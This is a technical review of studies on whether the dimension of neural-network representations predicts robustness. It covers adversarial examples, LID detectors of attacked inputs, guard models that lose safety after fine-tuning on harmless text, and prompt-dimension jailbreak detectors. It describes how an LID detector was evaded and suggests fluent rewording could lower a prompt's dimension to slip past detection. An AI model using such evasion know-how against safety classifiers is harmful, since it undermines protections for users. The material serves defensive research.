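Image networks with a higher effective dimension often transferred better to new classes. In studies that changed images slightly without changing their labels, lower dimension often went with better robustness. However, the perturbation studies measured the dimension of very different things, including the set of images that a network classifies as cats, the curvature of its loss, and the region around a single input. Few of these are comparable to the activations of a content classifier.

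Most of the studies use *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to change the classifier's output. Attacks on images usually have a limit, such as changing no color value by more than 8/255 of its range. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after the strongest attacks the testers can find within that limit.

### The images that a network accepts as a cat

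Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the dimension of a region of pixel space. A network's *perceptual manifold* for a class $c$ is the set of all images that it assigns to that class with high confidence:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > p_0\}.$$

$D$ is the number of color values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The threshold $p_0$ was 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet. The set for "cat" includes any meaningless pattern that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence.

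Salvatore and colleagues sample this set by starting from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusting its pixels to raise the network's confidence until it reaches the threshold. They compute PR and TwoNN from up to a million such images. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, PR was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. For an ordinary ImageNet network, PR was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a class. They call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

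Across 18 published CIFAR-10 networks, PR fell as robust accuracy rose. The same was true of published ImageNet networks. Salvatore and colleagues plot both results but report no correlation coefficient. In a CIFAR-10 network with 43% robust accuracy, PR ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000 depending on the class. In the most robust networks, it averaged about 250, which is still 25 times the value for photographs. In one of these networks, a few classes had a PR between 80 and 140, and some of their samples looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. Nearly all other samples looked like noise.

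The highest values may reveal little about the region. Pure noise of CIFAR-10 size has a true PR of 3,072, and the naive estimate from a million noise images is about 3,063. For ImageNet-sized noise, the estimate is about 130,800. The ordinary networks' values are almost the same as these estimates. If a network needs only a tiny change to classify noise as a cat, the sampling stops almost immediately and the images remain nearly pure noise. A robust network requires larger changes, which can lower PR. The correlation may therefore be partly circular, because fragile networks are by definition easy to fool.

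Differences in confidence could also contribute. Halving a network's logits doesn't change its classifications, so robust accuracy stays the same, but fewer images exceed a confidence of 0.9. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident in their correct answers, while ordinary ones often exceed 95%. Using a separate threshold for each network, such as its median confidence on correctly classified photographs, would show how much this matters.

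### Testing the distance argument

Salvatore and colleagues explain the correlation geometrically. A region with more dimensions fills more of pixel space, so any given image is closer to it and needs a smaller change to enter it. In their simplified model, the region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position. The expected squared distance from a random image to this ellipsoid is approximately

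$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0, \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each such direction adds 1/6. The second term is the distance beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the remaining directions.

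With $D = 3{,}072$, the squared distance to a very low-dimensional ellipsoid is about 500, almost the same as between two random images. Salvatore and colleagues report about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid with radii between 6 and 30. The formula gives only 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid gives about 52, which supports their figure.

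In the model, distance can fall as dimension rises, but it depends just as much on the region's size. A full-dimensional ball with a radius of 1 has a PR of 3,072, yet its squared distance from a random image is about 468. Because PR does not depend on size, a region with a high PR is not necessarily close to every image.

The distances in the model are also too large to explain successful attacks. A budget of 8/255 per color value allows a total squared distance of at most 3.0, far less than the model's 50. Salvatore and colleagues found that the distance from noise to the regions of real networks approached zero for the highest-dimensional regions. Real regions must therefore lie much closer to most images than a randomly placed ellipsoid does. Distances from photographs followed the same pattern, which makes the measurement more relevant to ordinary attacks.

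The corresponding region for a guard model would be the set of texts it classifies with high confidence as harmful, or as safe. Salvatore and colleagues suggest extending their work to language but did not test this. Sampling such a region requires searching for inputs that produce a chosen verdict, much as an attacker does, so a developer could not use it to get a quick warning from ordinary texts.

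### Data with fewer dimensions than pixels

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the dimension of the data. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 photographs at 9 to 32, depending on the method, although each photograph has 3,072 color values. For two-layer networks under simplifying assumptions, they proved that a wider gap between the intrinsic dimension and the number of input values makes a network easier to attack without making it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

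The extra weights make the classifier vulnerable to small perturbations. In directions along which a group's data do not vary, a weight only adds a constant to the score, so training on ordinary examples does little to remove it. An attacker, however, can change the input along these directions. Suppose 100 pixels that do not vary within the group each have a weight of 0.1. Increasing each pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 1. With 1,000 such pixels, increasing each by only 0.01 has the same effect.

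A network can have poor robustness even when its training data is low-dimensional, although a low-dimensional perceptual manifold is associated with good robustness. These results are compatible because an ordinary network may put images that vary in thousands of directions in the same class, even if its training photographs vary in only twenty.

In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness to attacks and likewise concluded that high input dimension is undesirable. They noted that most of the experiments used only images, and that reducing the dimension can also harm robustness by bringing the classes closer together.

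### Curvature of the loss

Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, link lower "effective dimensionality" to better robustness, but their measure describes a network's parameters instead of its activations. They start from the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the loss on test data curves as the weights change. If $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues and $z$ is a positive constant, the dimension is

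$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}.$$

A direction with curvature far above $z$ adds almost 1, and one with curvature far below $z$ adds almost nothing. With $z = 1$, the eigenvalues 10, 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 give 3.9. Multiplying them all by ten raises the result to 5.7 but leaves PR at 3.03. The two measures use different formulas and are computed on different objects, and a low value of one does not imply a low value of the other.

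Khachaturov and Mullins tested several families of image networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. To allow for differences in ordinary accuracy, they divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy without an attack. Networks with a lower dimension generally kept more of their accuracy under attack and when the images contained random noise. The main exceptions were ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on the CIFAR collections. Under one attack, some VGG networks did better when their dimension was higher.

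Khachaturov and Mullins also compared training methods and found that training on attacked images lowered the dimension in nearly all cases. After they removed outliers, a linear fit explained at least 73% of the variation in robustness for each of three network designs, and each 10-point decrease in dimension was associated with retaining about 5.5 percentage points more accuracy. These training methods are designed to improve robustness, so they could produce the correlation even if the dimension had no effect of its own. Network size is another possible cause, because larger networks usually had a lower dimension and, within a family, tended to be more robust. Khachaturov and Mullins say their results do not establish causation.

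### Random damage and deliberate attacks

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, did measure activations. They counted the principal directions that hold 95% of the variance in each layer of three image networks. Their experiment controlled a related property, *class selectivity*, which describes how strongly a unit prefers one class. If a unit's average activation is $\mu_{\max}$ for its favorite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ for the others, its selectivity is

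$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

A unit's selectivity is 0 if it responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds only to one class, such as cats. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalized selectivity. They then tested the networks on images damaged by blur, fog and the like (the *average case*) and on images altered by deliberate attacks (the *worst case*).

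Reducing selectivity raised an 18-layer network's accuracy on damaged images from 13.5% to 17%, with gains for all 15 types of damage. But it also made networks less robust to attacks, and it raised the dimension of their early layers. Higher dimension was therefore associated with better robustness to random damage but worse robustness to attacks in the same networks. Estimates of intrinsic dimension gave similar results.

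A classifier can be robust to random changes but not to attacks. Suppose its score is the average of 100 coordinates. Independent random changes with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate largely cancel, so they typically move the score by only about 0.1. An attacker who pushes every coordinate by 1 in the same direction moves it by 1. Averaging more coordinates reduces the effect of the random changes but not the effect of this attack.

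The calculation does not explain why robustness to attacks became worse. Leavitt and Morcos found a more direct explanation, which is that the outputs of low-selectivity networks responded more strongly to small changes in the input. They also measured the displacement of each image's activations by subtracting the original activations from those after the change. Attacks spread these displacements over more directions of the early layers than random damage did, especially in low-selectivity networks. As with rewordings, the number of directions alone does not determine whether the verdict changes, because only displacements that affect the score can change it.

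The experiment deliberately changed selectivity, and dimension may have changed only as a side effect, so it gives better evidence about selectivity than about dimension. Leavitt and Morcos also caution against extending the results beyond image networks. If the trade-off did hold for text, a guard with higher-dimensional early layers might handle ordinary paraphrases better but be easier to evade by trying different spellings until one gets through.

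### Detecting a single adversarial input

Intrinsic dimension can also be estimated around a single input. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) used this *local intrinsic dimension* (LID) to detect attacked images. They compared an image's activation with those of about 100 normal images and applied the maximum likelihood estimator to the distances to its nearest neighbors, usually 20. If the other 19 neighbors are half as far away as the twentieth, the estimate is about 1.5. If they are 90% as far away, it is about 10.

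An attack tends to push an activation slightly off the surface on which normal ones lie, so its neighbors may come from several parts of the data. Ma and colleagues expected this to raise LID and found that it did, most clearly in the last layers. They computed LID in every layer and trained a linear classifier on the results to separate attacked images from normal and randomly perturbed ones. The classifier's AUC against the most effective attack they tried was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.98 and 0.99 on two digit datasets. Its AUC against a simpler attack on CIFAR-10 was 0.82.

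They also tried an attack designed to keep LID low while changing the classifier's decision. It failed every time against the full detector and at least 95.7% of the time against a version that used one layer. This seemed to show that the detector could withstand an attacker who knew about it.

Later tests did not support that conclusion. Ma and colleagues had run their most effective attack at a low confidence setting, which produces images that the network barely misclassifies. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) reports that Athalye and colleagues got past the detector with attacks that continue until the network is confident in the wrong answer. Lu and colleagues then trained the detector on such attacks, which were not designed to avoid it. On CIFAR-10, it caught 89% of low-confidence examples from one method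 but only about 40% at the highest confidence. When they trained it on a mixture of confidence levels, it caught less than 45% at every level.

Attacks built on a different network were also hard to detect, but some of the low detection rates are misleading. The detector flagged only 1% of one set of CIFAR-10 images, but the network still classified 96% of that set correctly, so few of the attacks had succeeded. The result for handwritten digits is more worrying, because one attack left only 2% of the images correctly classified and the detector flagged 31%.

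Text presents a further difficulty because a prompt consists of many tokens. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that neither the average LID of a prompt's tokens nor a single intrinsic dimension for all of them separated adversarial prompts from harmless ones. The paper therefore also examines PromptLID, which compares whole prompts with one another. A moderator who wants to use any of these detectors should test it against users who know about it and keep trying new wordings.

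LID is measured around one input in one network. A high value may be a reason to check that input, but the detector results do not show whether networks with higher average LID are less robust.

### The width of word embeddings

In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) varied the width of the word embeddings in text classifiers, rather than the effective dimension of a hidden layer. They trained networks with ten embedding widths, from 100 to 1,100, to classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. For each network, they built an attack that replaces words with close synonyms until the classification changes, then tested the altered texts on networks of all ten widths.

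Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that each attack worked well only on the network it was built for. On film reviews, accuracy fell from at least 91% to 22–33% when the attack was used on a network of the width it was built for, and to 68–86% on networks of other widths. They attribute the difference to width, but they compared only one network per width, so every change of width was also a change of network. The attack stops as soon as it fools its target, and such a narrow success may not carry over even to a second network of the same width. Training two networks per width would separate these explanations.

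The results for matching widths also show no consistent benefit from wider or narrower embeddings. On film reviews, accuracy under attack averaged 29% for the five narrower networks and 25% for the five wider ones. On tweets, the averages were 60% and 65%. Neither comparison tests effective dimension, because a layer may not use all the directions available to it.

### Sorting the results by object

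| Study | Dimension measured | Change to the input | Relation to robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvatore and colleagues | Images a network confidently assigns to a class | Attacks | Lower is better |
| Haldar and colleagues | Gap between input width and the data's intrinsic dimension | Attacks | Smaller gap is better |
| Khachaturov and Mullins | Curvature of the loss over parameters | Attacks and random noise | Lower is usually better |
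| Leavitt and Morcos | Activations, especially in early layers | Blur, fog and similar damage | Higher is better |
| Leavitt and Morcos | Activations, especially in early layers | Attacks | Lower is better |
| Ma and colleagues | Neighborhood of one input's activation | Attacks | Higher for attacked inputs; no comparison of networks |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Width of word embeddings | Synonym replacement | No consistent relation |

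Several findings appear to conflict only because they come from measuring the dimension of different things. A network can keep many distinctions in its last hidden layer, which helps with new classes, and still assign only a narrow set of images to each class. Its activations would then have a high PR and its perceptual manifolds a low one. Similarly, Khachaturov and Mullins found that lower dimension in the parameters went with better robustness to random noise, while Leavitt and Morcos found that higher dimension in the activations went with better robustness to damaged images.

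Leavitt and Morcos measured the same activations for both kinds of change, so the reversal within their networks remains. Anyone who claims that higher activation dimension makes a classifier more or less robust therefore has to specify whether someone chose the changes to defeat the classifier.

Leavitt and Morcos's result for damaged images also differs from that of Chou and colleagues, who found that ordinary accuracy predicted performance on such images better than dimension did. Both studies measured activations, but Chou and colleagues used the last hidden layer and varied the training settings. Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity directly and found the clearest differences in early layers. Measuring early and late layers in both sets of networks would show whether the choice of layer explains the disagreement.

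## What studies of text and safety classifiers found

No published study appears to have directly tested whether the effective dimension of content classifiers, measured on ordinary text as PR, effective rank or intrinsic dimension, predicts their failures on reworded or shifted text, although a lesser-known one may exist. Pinneri and Louizos measured flip rates in six guard models but not their dimension, and Shah and colleagues counted the directions of 55 harm probes but did not reword any prompts. Other studies of text models relate dimension to ordinary accuracy, transfer between tasks, damage from fine-tuning, or properties of single prompts.

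### Accuracy of fine-tuned encoders

In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) defines effective dimension as PR. He fine-tuned eight encoders from the BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DistilBERT families to label film reviews as positive or negative, then computed the PR of each encoder's last layer with both classes pooled. More accurate encoders had a lower PR, with a correlation of −0.96. ELECTRA-base had a PR of 1.27 and was 95.3% accurate, while BERT-tiny had a PR of 4.43 and was 83.5% accurate. Larger encoders were also more accurate, but the correlation was still −0.90 after Yadav adjusted for the number of parameters.

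The gap between the two classes could explain most of this. The squared shares of variance add up to 1/PR, which lies between the square of the largest share and the largest share itself. A PR of 1.27 therefore means that one direction holds between 79% and 89% of the variance. In a network fine-tuned on two labels, that direction probably separates the labels. Better separation raises accuracy and pushes pooled PR towards 1, so the correlation may provide little information about the rest of the layer. Computing PR within each class would show whether the encoders differ in any other way.

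Yadav repeated the measurement for four encoders on a three-label task, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correlation was again strongly negative. He reports −0.94, though the four published pairs of values give −0.99.

He also examined "total compression", the logarithm of the ratio of the last layer's PR to the first layer's. On film reviews, its correlation with accuracy was −0.60. The paper says all its correlations for these encoders are significant at the 1% level, but with eight models that requires a correlation stronger than about 0.83, and −0.60 is not significant even at the 5% level.

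### The sign reverses for images

Yadav found the opposite relation among 52 published ImageNet classifiers. Networks with a higher PR in the last layer were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.50, or 0.67 after adjusting for size.

The number of classes may contribute to the reversal. After complete neural collapse, pooled PR equals the number of classes minus one, which is 999 for ImageNet and 1 for film reviews, so separating the classes well takes many more directions on ImageNet. If this explains the reversal, both correlations would reflect how well the networks separate their classes, and neither would show that high or low dimension is good in itself.

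Yadav's smaller image networks do not fit this explanation neatly. He trained 11 of them on CIFAR-10, and the most accurate had the highest PR. DenseNet121 reached 95.3% accuracy with a PR of 4.2, while MobileNetV3-Small reached 84.0% with a PR of 1.9. When he retrained DenseNet121 and two ResNets for another experiment, they were only 86–88% accurate, but their PR was 9.2–10.0, more than twice as high as before. Higher PR therefore went with higher accuracy across different designs, but with lower accuracy between the two versions of each retrained design.

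In that second experiment, he added random noise to the activations, which raised PR and lowered accuracy. He takes the correlation of −0.94 between the two changes as evidence that effective dimension affects accuracy. But noise raises PR whether or not it harms the classification. In DenseNet121, PR rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 76 percentage points, while in ResNet18, PR rose from 9.8 to 229 and accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. The ResNet18 result suggests instead that PR can change greatly with little effect on a classifier's decisions.

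### Fifteen language models without a test of accuracy

Yadav also reports in the abstract that compression correlates at 0.69 with "representation quality" in 15 language models from the GPT-2, OPT, Qwen, SmolLM and Phi families. He ran 2,000 news articles through the models without fine-tuning them. He used the last layer's PR as the measure of quality and did not measure how accurately the models could classify the articles.

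A correlation is almost guaranteed, because the last layer's PR is part of the formula for compression. The published values imply that the first layer's PR was between about 2.1 and 4.1 in all 15 models, whereas the last layer's ranged from 4.2 to 40.7. Compression is therefore roughly the logarithm of the last layer's PR, minus a constant. The correlation computed from the published values is about 0.93, higher than the reported 0.69. Neither correlation is evidence that models with a higher PR classify news better or handle rewording better.

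### Changing the dimension during fine-tuning

Experiments that deliberately change the dimension are more useful than comparisons of existing models. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) did this with BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT by adding a term to the training loss that makes the variance either more or less even across directions. Making it more even raised the TwoNN intrinsic dimension of the activations and worsened performance, while making it less even compressed the activations and improved performance. This agrees with the negative correlation that Yadav found in encoders, but the experiments again measured performance on the task the models were fine-tuned for rather than robustness.

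Compression may have a drawback that such a test cannot detect. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) describe *representational collapse* as the loss, during fine-tuning, of general information that the pretrained model held. They suggest that fine-tuning reduces this information to what the immediate task requires.

The researchers measured collapse with linear probes. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews, froze it, and trained a new linear layer for each of six other language tasks. The probes performed worse after ordinary fine-tuning than after the alternatives they tried. They also fine-tuned models on four tasks in succession and probed for the original task after each step. With ordinary fine-tuning, probe accuracy fell over the sequence.

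Their remedy, R3F, trains the classifier to give nearly the same output when someone adds a little random noise $z$ to the token embeddings $x$. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}_S\big(g(f(x)) \,\|\, g(f(x+z))\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss, $f$ produces the activation, $g$ turns it into label probabilities, and $\mathrm{KL}_S$ measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. In their tests, R3F and a close variant preserved more information for the other tasks. The method resembles the consistency training of guard models, except that the changes are tiny random displacements instead of paraphrases.

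Aghajanyan and colleagues did not measure effective dimension. Representational collapse differs from neural collapse. A model could lose the information needed for another task while its participation ratio stays the same, because other variation may replace what was lost.

### A later test of representational collapse

Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, repeated the probing test on a larger scale with BERT-large. They fine-tuned the model on each of eight tasks in turn, and each time trained new linear heads for the 12 remaining tasks. The average score was 39.4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 38.5 after R3F, so the earlier remedy did not help. The base model and training settings differed from those of Aghajanyan and colleagues, which may explain the different result.

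The paper's own method, REPINA, adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss for changing a text's activation. In the simplest version, the penalty is the squared distance between the activations before and after fine-tuning. Another version allows changes that a small network can undo, because shifting or rotating all activations together loses no information. The two versions scored 48.1 and 47.1 on the probing test.

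Unlike Aghajanyan and colleagues, they also examined the spectrum. They computed the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between activations and took the geometric mean of the $k$ largest:

$$\mathrm{GM}_k = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\right)^{1/k}.$$

With $k = 5$, $\mathrm{GM}_k$ was 396 for ordinary fine-tuning, 397 for R3F and 584 for the simplest version of REPINA. Razdaibiedina and colleagues take a high value as evidence that the activations are well spread out. But $\mathrm{GM}_k$ also depends on how large the activations are. Doubling every activation quadruples $\mathrm{GM}_k$ and leaves PR unchanged, so REPINA's higher value does not establish that it raised the effective dimension.

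The relation between this measure and transfer also depends on $k$. Across the paper's seven fine-tuning methods, the published averages for the probing test correlate at 0.77 with those for $\mathrm{GM}_5$ but only 0.41 with those for $\mathrm{GM}_{20}$, mainly because the second version of REPINA transferred well despite a low $\mathrm{GM}_{20}$. Seven methods are too few to tell which correlation is more typical.

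The same paper includes a test of same-label shift, in which models trained to classify reviews from one source classified reviews from another. The table gives the percentage-point improvement of the simplest version of REPINA over ordinary fine-tuning.

| Trained on | Tested on | Gain on the training source | Gain on the other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 1.0 | 0.7 |
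| Yelp | Amazon | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Amazon | Yelp | 2.1 | 1.1 |

REPINA improved the models by an average of 0.8 points on both familiar and shifted reviews, so it did not reduce how much they lost when the source changed. Razdaibiedina and colleagues did not relate these gains to the models' spectra. Their experiment is still one of the few on text that combine a method meant to preserve the spread of activations with a test on shifted inputs.

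### Guard models fine-tuned on harmless text

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, to simulate a company adapting a guard to its own field. They compared how often each guard refused 20 harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning. The refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% in Granite Guardian and from 35% to 5% in WildGuard, but rose from 5% to 15% in Llama Guard 3.

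They also compared the last layer's activations for harmful and harmless prompts before and after fine-tuning. Their *Fisher score* is the distance between the two class means divided by the sum of the two classes' typical spreads. CKA measures the similarity between two sets of activations. It is 1 if the prompts keep the same arrangement relative to one another and 0 if none of that arrangement remains.

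| | Granite Guardian, 2B | WildGuard, 7B | Llama Guard 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of 20 prompts | 17 → 0 | 7 → 1 | 1 → 3 |
| Fisher score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.97 → 1.01 | 0.62 → 0.47 |
| Distance between class means | 12.19 → 0.00 | 11.03 → 7.94 | 12.34 → 9.97 |
| CKA after fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The refusal counts are a doubtful measure of a guard's performance. Hossain and colleagues searched the outputs for keywords that indicate a refusal, but Llama Guard is meant to output "safe" or "unsafe". Before fine-tuning, it refused one prompt, complied with one and gave an "ambiguous" response to the other 18. Many of those 18 could have been correct verdicts. Fine-tuning on Alpaca also trains a model to answer instructions instead of classifying them, so a fine-tuned guard may stop giving verdicts even if its activations still separate harmful from harmless prompts.

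Something like this may have happened in WildGuard. Its class means moved closer together, but the spread within the classes shrank by about as much, so the Fisher score rose slightly, even though refusals fell. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the damage was in how the model used the activations to reach a decision. The higher score contradicts their broader conclusion that the Fisher score is a reliable warning sign of failure.

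WildGuard's decline also appeared in a larger test on four public benchmarks. The share of attacks that Llama Guard 3 judged successful rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. This is better evidence of harm than six fewer refusals, although Llama Guard 3 is itself a guard model and can make mistakes.

The result for Granite Guardian may have a different cause. The distance between the class means, the Fisher score, CKA and the similarity of each activation to its original all fell to 0.00. All four would be zero if the fine-tuned model returned zeros for every prompt, which a numerical error could cause. Hossain and colleagues report that the model's outputs had become incoherent, which also suggests a general breakdown rather than a specific loss of safety information. A collapse this complete is surprising, because fine-tuning lasted only about 190 updates and made a low-rank change to the weights. Repeating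 the run with different random seeds and testing the model on harmless questions would help settle this.

### Whether concentrated safety directions explain the damage

Hossain and colleagues propose that the collapse occurs because specialized guards represent safety in a few highly informative directions, so fine-tuning can destroy the whole representation at once. If they are right, a low effective dimension would be a warning sign. However, they did not use PR, rank or any other count to measure how concentrated the guards' representations were before fine-tuning.

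They instead use a *drift ratio*. For each guard, they select 32 directions from the original activations, which they call the safety subspace. They then measure how far fine-tuning moves the activations within those directions and divide that by the total distance moved. The ratio was 0.77 for Granite Guardian, 0.65 for WildGuard and 0.51 for Llama Guard. Ranking the guards by their decline in refusals gives the same order. However, the ratio measures where the change occurred, not how many directions carried safety information before fine-tuning. A guard could have a ratio of 0.77 whether it represented safety evenly in all 32 directions or in only one.

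Hossain and colleagues describe the 0.77 figure as 77% of all activation change, which also overstates the share, because 0.77 is a ratio of lengths. If a displacement has length 1 and the part inside the subspace has length 0.77, the part outside has length 0.64. Measured by squared length, which corresponds to variance, only 59% of the change lies inside the subspace.

Most of the 32 directions are not specific to safety either. Hossain and colleagues add the difference between the class means with extra weight, so it dominates one direction. The others mainly describe how prompts within the same class differ. The study's 80 probe prompts include only 38 distinct harmful and 20 distinct harmless ones, which can supply at most 57 directions. The "safety subspace" therefore covers more than half of the available directions and may include differences in topic and wording.

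If Granite Guardian's activations did become zero, the displacement of each activation would be the original activation with its sign reversed. The ratio of 0.77 would then measure how much of the original activation lay in the 32 directions and would not show which directions fine-tuning selectively affected.

Hossain and colleagues also tested a defence that penalizes movement in the 32 directions during fine-tuning, with larger penalties for directions in which the activations are large. With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the prompts and CKA was 0.98. WildGuard's attack rate on the four benchmarks fell to 3.6%, lower than before any fine-tuning. The penalty helped, but any restraint on the activations might have prevented a breakdown. Penalizing 32 random directions by a similar amount would test whether the choice of directions matters.

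A direct test of the concentration hypothesis would measure, before fine-tuning, each guard's within-class PR and the number of directions needed to separate harmful from harmless prompts. It would need many more than three guards. Even then, it would only show whether these measurements predict damage from changes to the weights. Rewording a prompt changes the input, not the weights, so a guard could be fragile under fine-tuning but robust to rewording.

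Sahoo and colleagues also compared class separation with robustness to changes in activations. The Fisher ratio was 4.23 for their smaller, base model and 3.12 for their larger, instruction-tuned one. At the largest disturbance, AUC fell by 39% for the smaller model and 41% for the larger, a small difference given that both probes had dropped nearly to chance. Their separability scores, like the Fisher scores of the three guards, measure how far apart the classes lie, not the number of dimensions.

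Failures may also originate in individual components, such as one of the attention heads that move information between tokens. Suppose a toxicity classifier relies on a head that recognizes insults by their spelling. Writing "muppet" as "mupp3t" could cause that head to miss the insult, even if the layer varies along hundreds of directions. A tester could look for such heads by switching heads off one at a time and comparing the effect on original and altered texts. PR would not identify the head responsible, because it summarizes the whole layer.

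### The dimension of a single prompt

Some researchers use dimension to classify text rather than to predict a classifier's robustness. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) treat a prompt's tokens as a cloud of points and estimate the cloud's intrinsic dimension in every layer of Llama 3 8B. They use GRIDE, an estimator related to TwoNN that here compares the distances from each token to its second and fourth nearest neighbors. A linear classifier then uses these estimates to decide whether the prompt is malicious.

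They tested this on three datasets with prompts of 500–1,000 tokens. For comparison, they trained another linear classifier on entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are at each layer. They also ran two guard models on the same prompts.

| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | Entropy | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 96% | 64% | 58% |
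| Jailbreak | 92% | 65% | 53% | 52% |
| Attack | 90% | 98% | 80% | 67% |

The comparison favors the two linear classifiers because Viswanathan and colleagues trained them, but not the guards, on part of each dataset. The harmless texts in the Attack dataset came from a separate general collection, so a classifier could do well there by distinguishing prompts written for a chatbot from web pages and scientific papers, without recognizing malice.

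Results on shorter prompts raise further doubts. With 100–200 tokens, accuracy based on intrinsic dimension was 79% on Malicious, 60% on Jailbreak and 89% on Attack. Estimates from fewer points are less precise, which explains some of the decline. On Jailbreak, however, accuracy stayed between 59% and 68% for prompts of up to 500 tokens and was 92% for longer ones. Accuracy based on entropy was 88–98% on the shorter prompts and 65% on the longer ones. The harmful and harmless prompts may differ in other ways within each range of lengths.

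Viswanathan and colleagues tested the classifier on datasets it was not trained on and describe the transfer as robust, particularly after training on Malicious or Attack. This is a useful test of how the classifier handles new data with the same labels, but they did not reword the prompts.

Rewording could matter, because intrinsic dimension follows how predictable a text is. In four language models, prompts whose tokens the model found more surprising had a higher intrinsic dimension. Shuffling the tokens raised it as well. Viswanathan and colleagues give a simplified explanation in which a model spreads its predictions over $D$ possible tokens, with every set of probabilities equally likely. The expected entropy is then

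$$\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{1}{k} - 1,$$

which is 1.93 for 10 tokens and 2.60 for 20. More dimensions thus mean more uncertainty. An attacker who rewrites a clumsy prompt in fluent prose might lower its intrinsic dimension without changing what it asks for.

These estimates, like those of Pedashenko and colleagues, cannot be used as the dimension of a classifier's layer. Viswanathan and colleagues put the intrinsic dimension of one prompt's tokens at around 10, compared with around 40 for the last tokens of many prompts. Shuffling raises the dimension of the tokens within a prompt, but earlier work that they cite found that it lowers the dimension across prompts.

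*Persistent homology dimension* is another estimate of dimension computed from the tokens of one text, and researchers have used it to distinguish human from machine writing. One way to compute it is the shortest-network method that Mordacq and colleagues favor. For $n$ tokens in $d$ dimensions, the network's length grows roughly as $n^{1-1/d}$. Quadrupling the number of tokens therefore multiplies the length by about 3.48 in ten dimensions and 3.36 in eight. These differ by less than 4%, so reliable estimates require long texts. If one chatbot rewords another's text, the result is still machine-written, and a detector should still classify it that way. However, a detector's success on reworded text would not show whether a toxicity classifier can handle the same rewording.

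*Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2023) uses another definition of intrinsic dimension, based on the model's attention values, and relates it to whether a chatbot produces toxic text. Producing toxic text is different from a classifier's error, since a classifier can correctly flag that text.

### Using fewer dimensions to monitor a guard

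High dimension can also interfere with the tools that monitor a classifier. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) studied a method that attaches a set of possible labels to each verdict. The set is designed to include the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. When the inputs shift, the method gives more weight to older labeled examples that resemble the new texts. With high-dimensional activations, this weighting failed without warning for three of four safety classifiers.

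Such weights can fail if they concentrate on a few examples. Suppose one of 1,000 labeled texts receives half of the total weight and the others share the rest equally. The effective number of examples, calculated with the PR formula using weights in place of eigenvalues, is then only about 4.

The paper's remedy was to keep only the top 32 principal directions of the activations. On text from a later period, this increased the share of label sets that contained the correct answer by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 points for ShieldGemma. The guards' verdicts did not change, because the reduced activations were used only to compute the weights. The improvement therefore supports reducing dimension in a monitoring tool, but it was measured only for this kind of shift.

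## Testing whether dimension predicts failure in a set of classifiers

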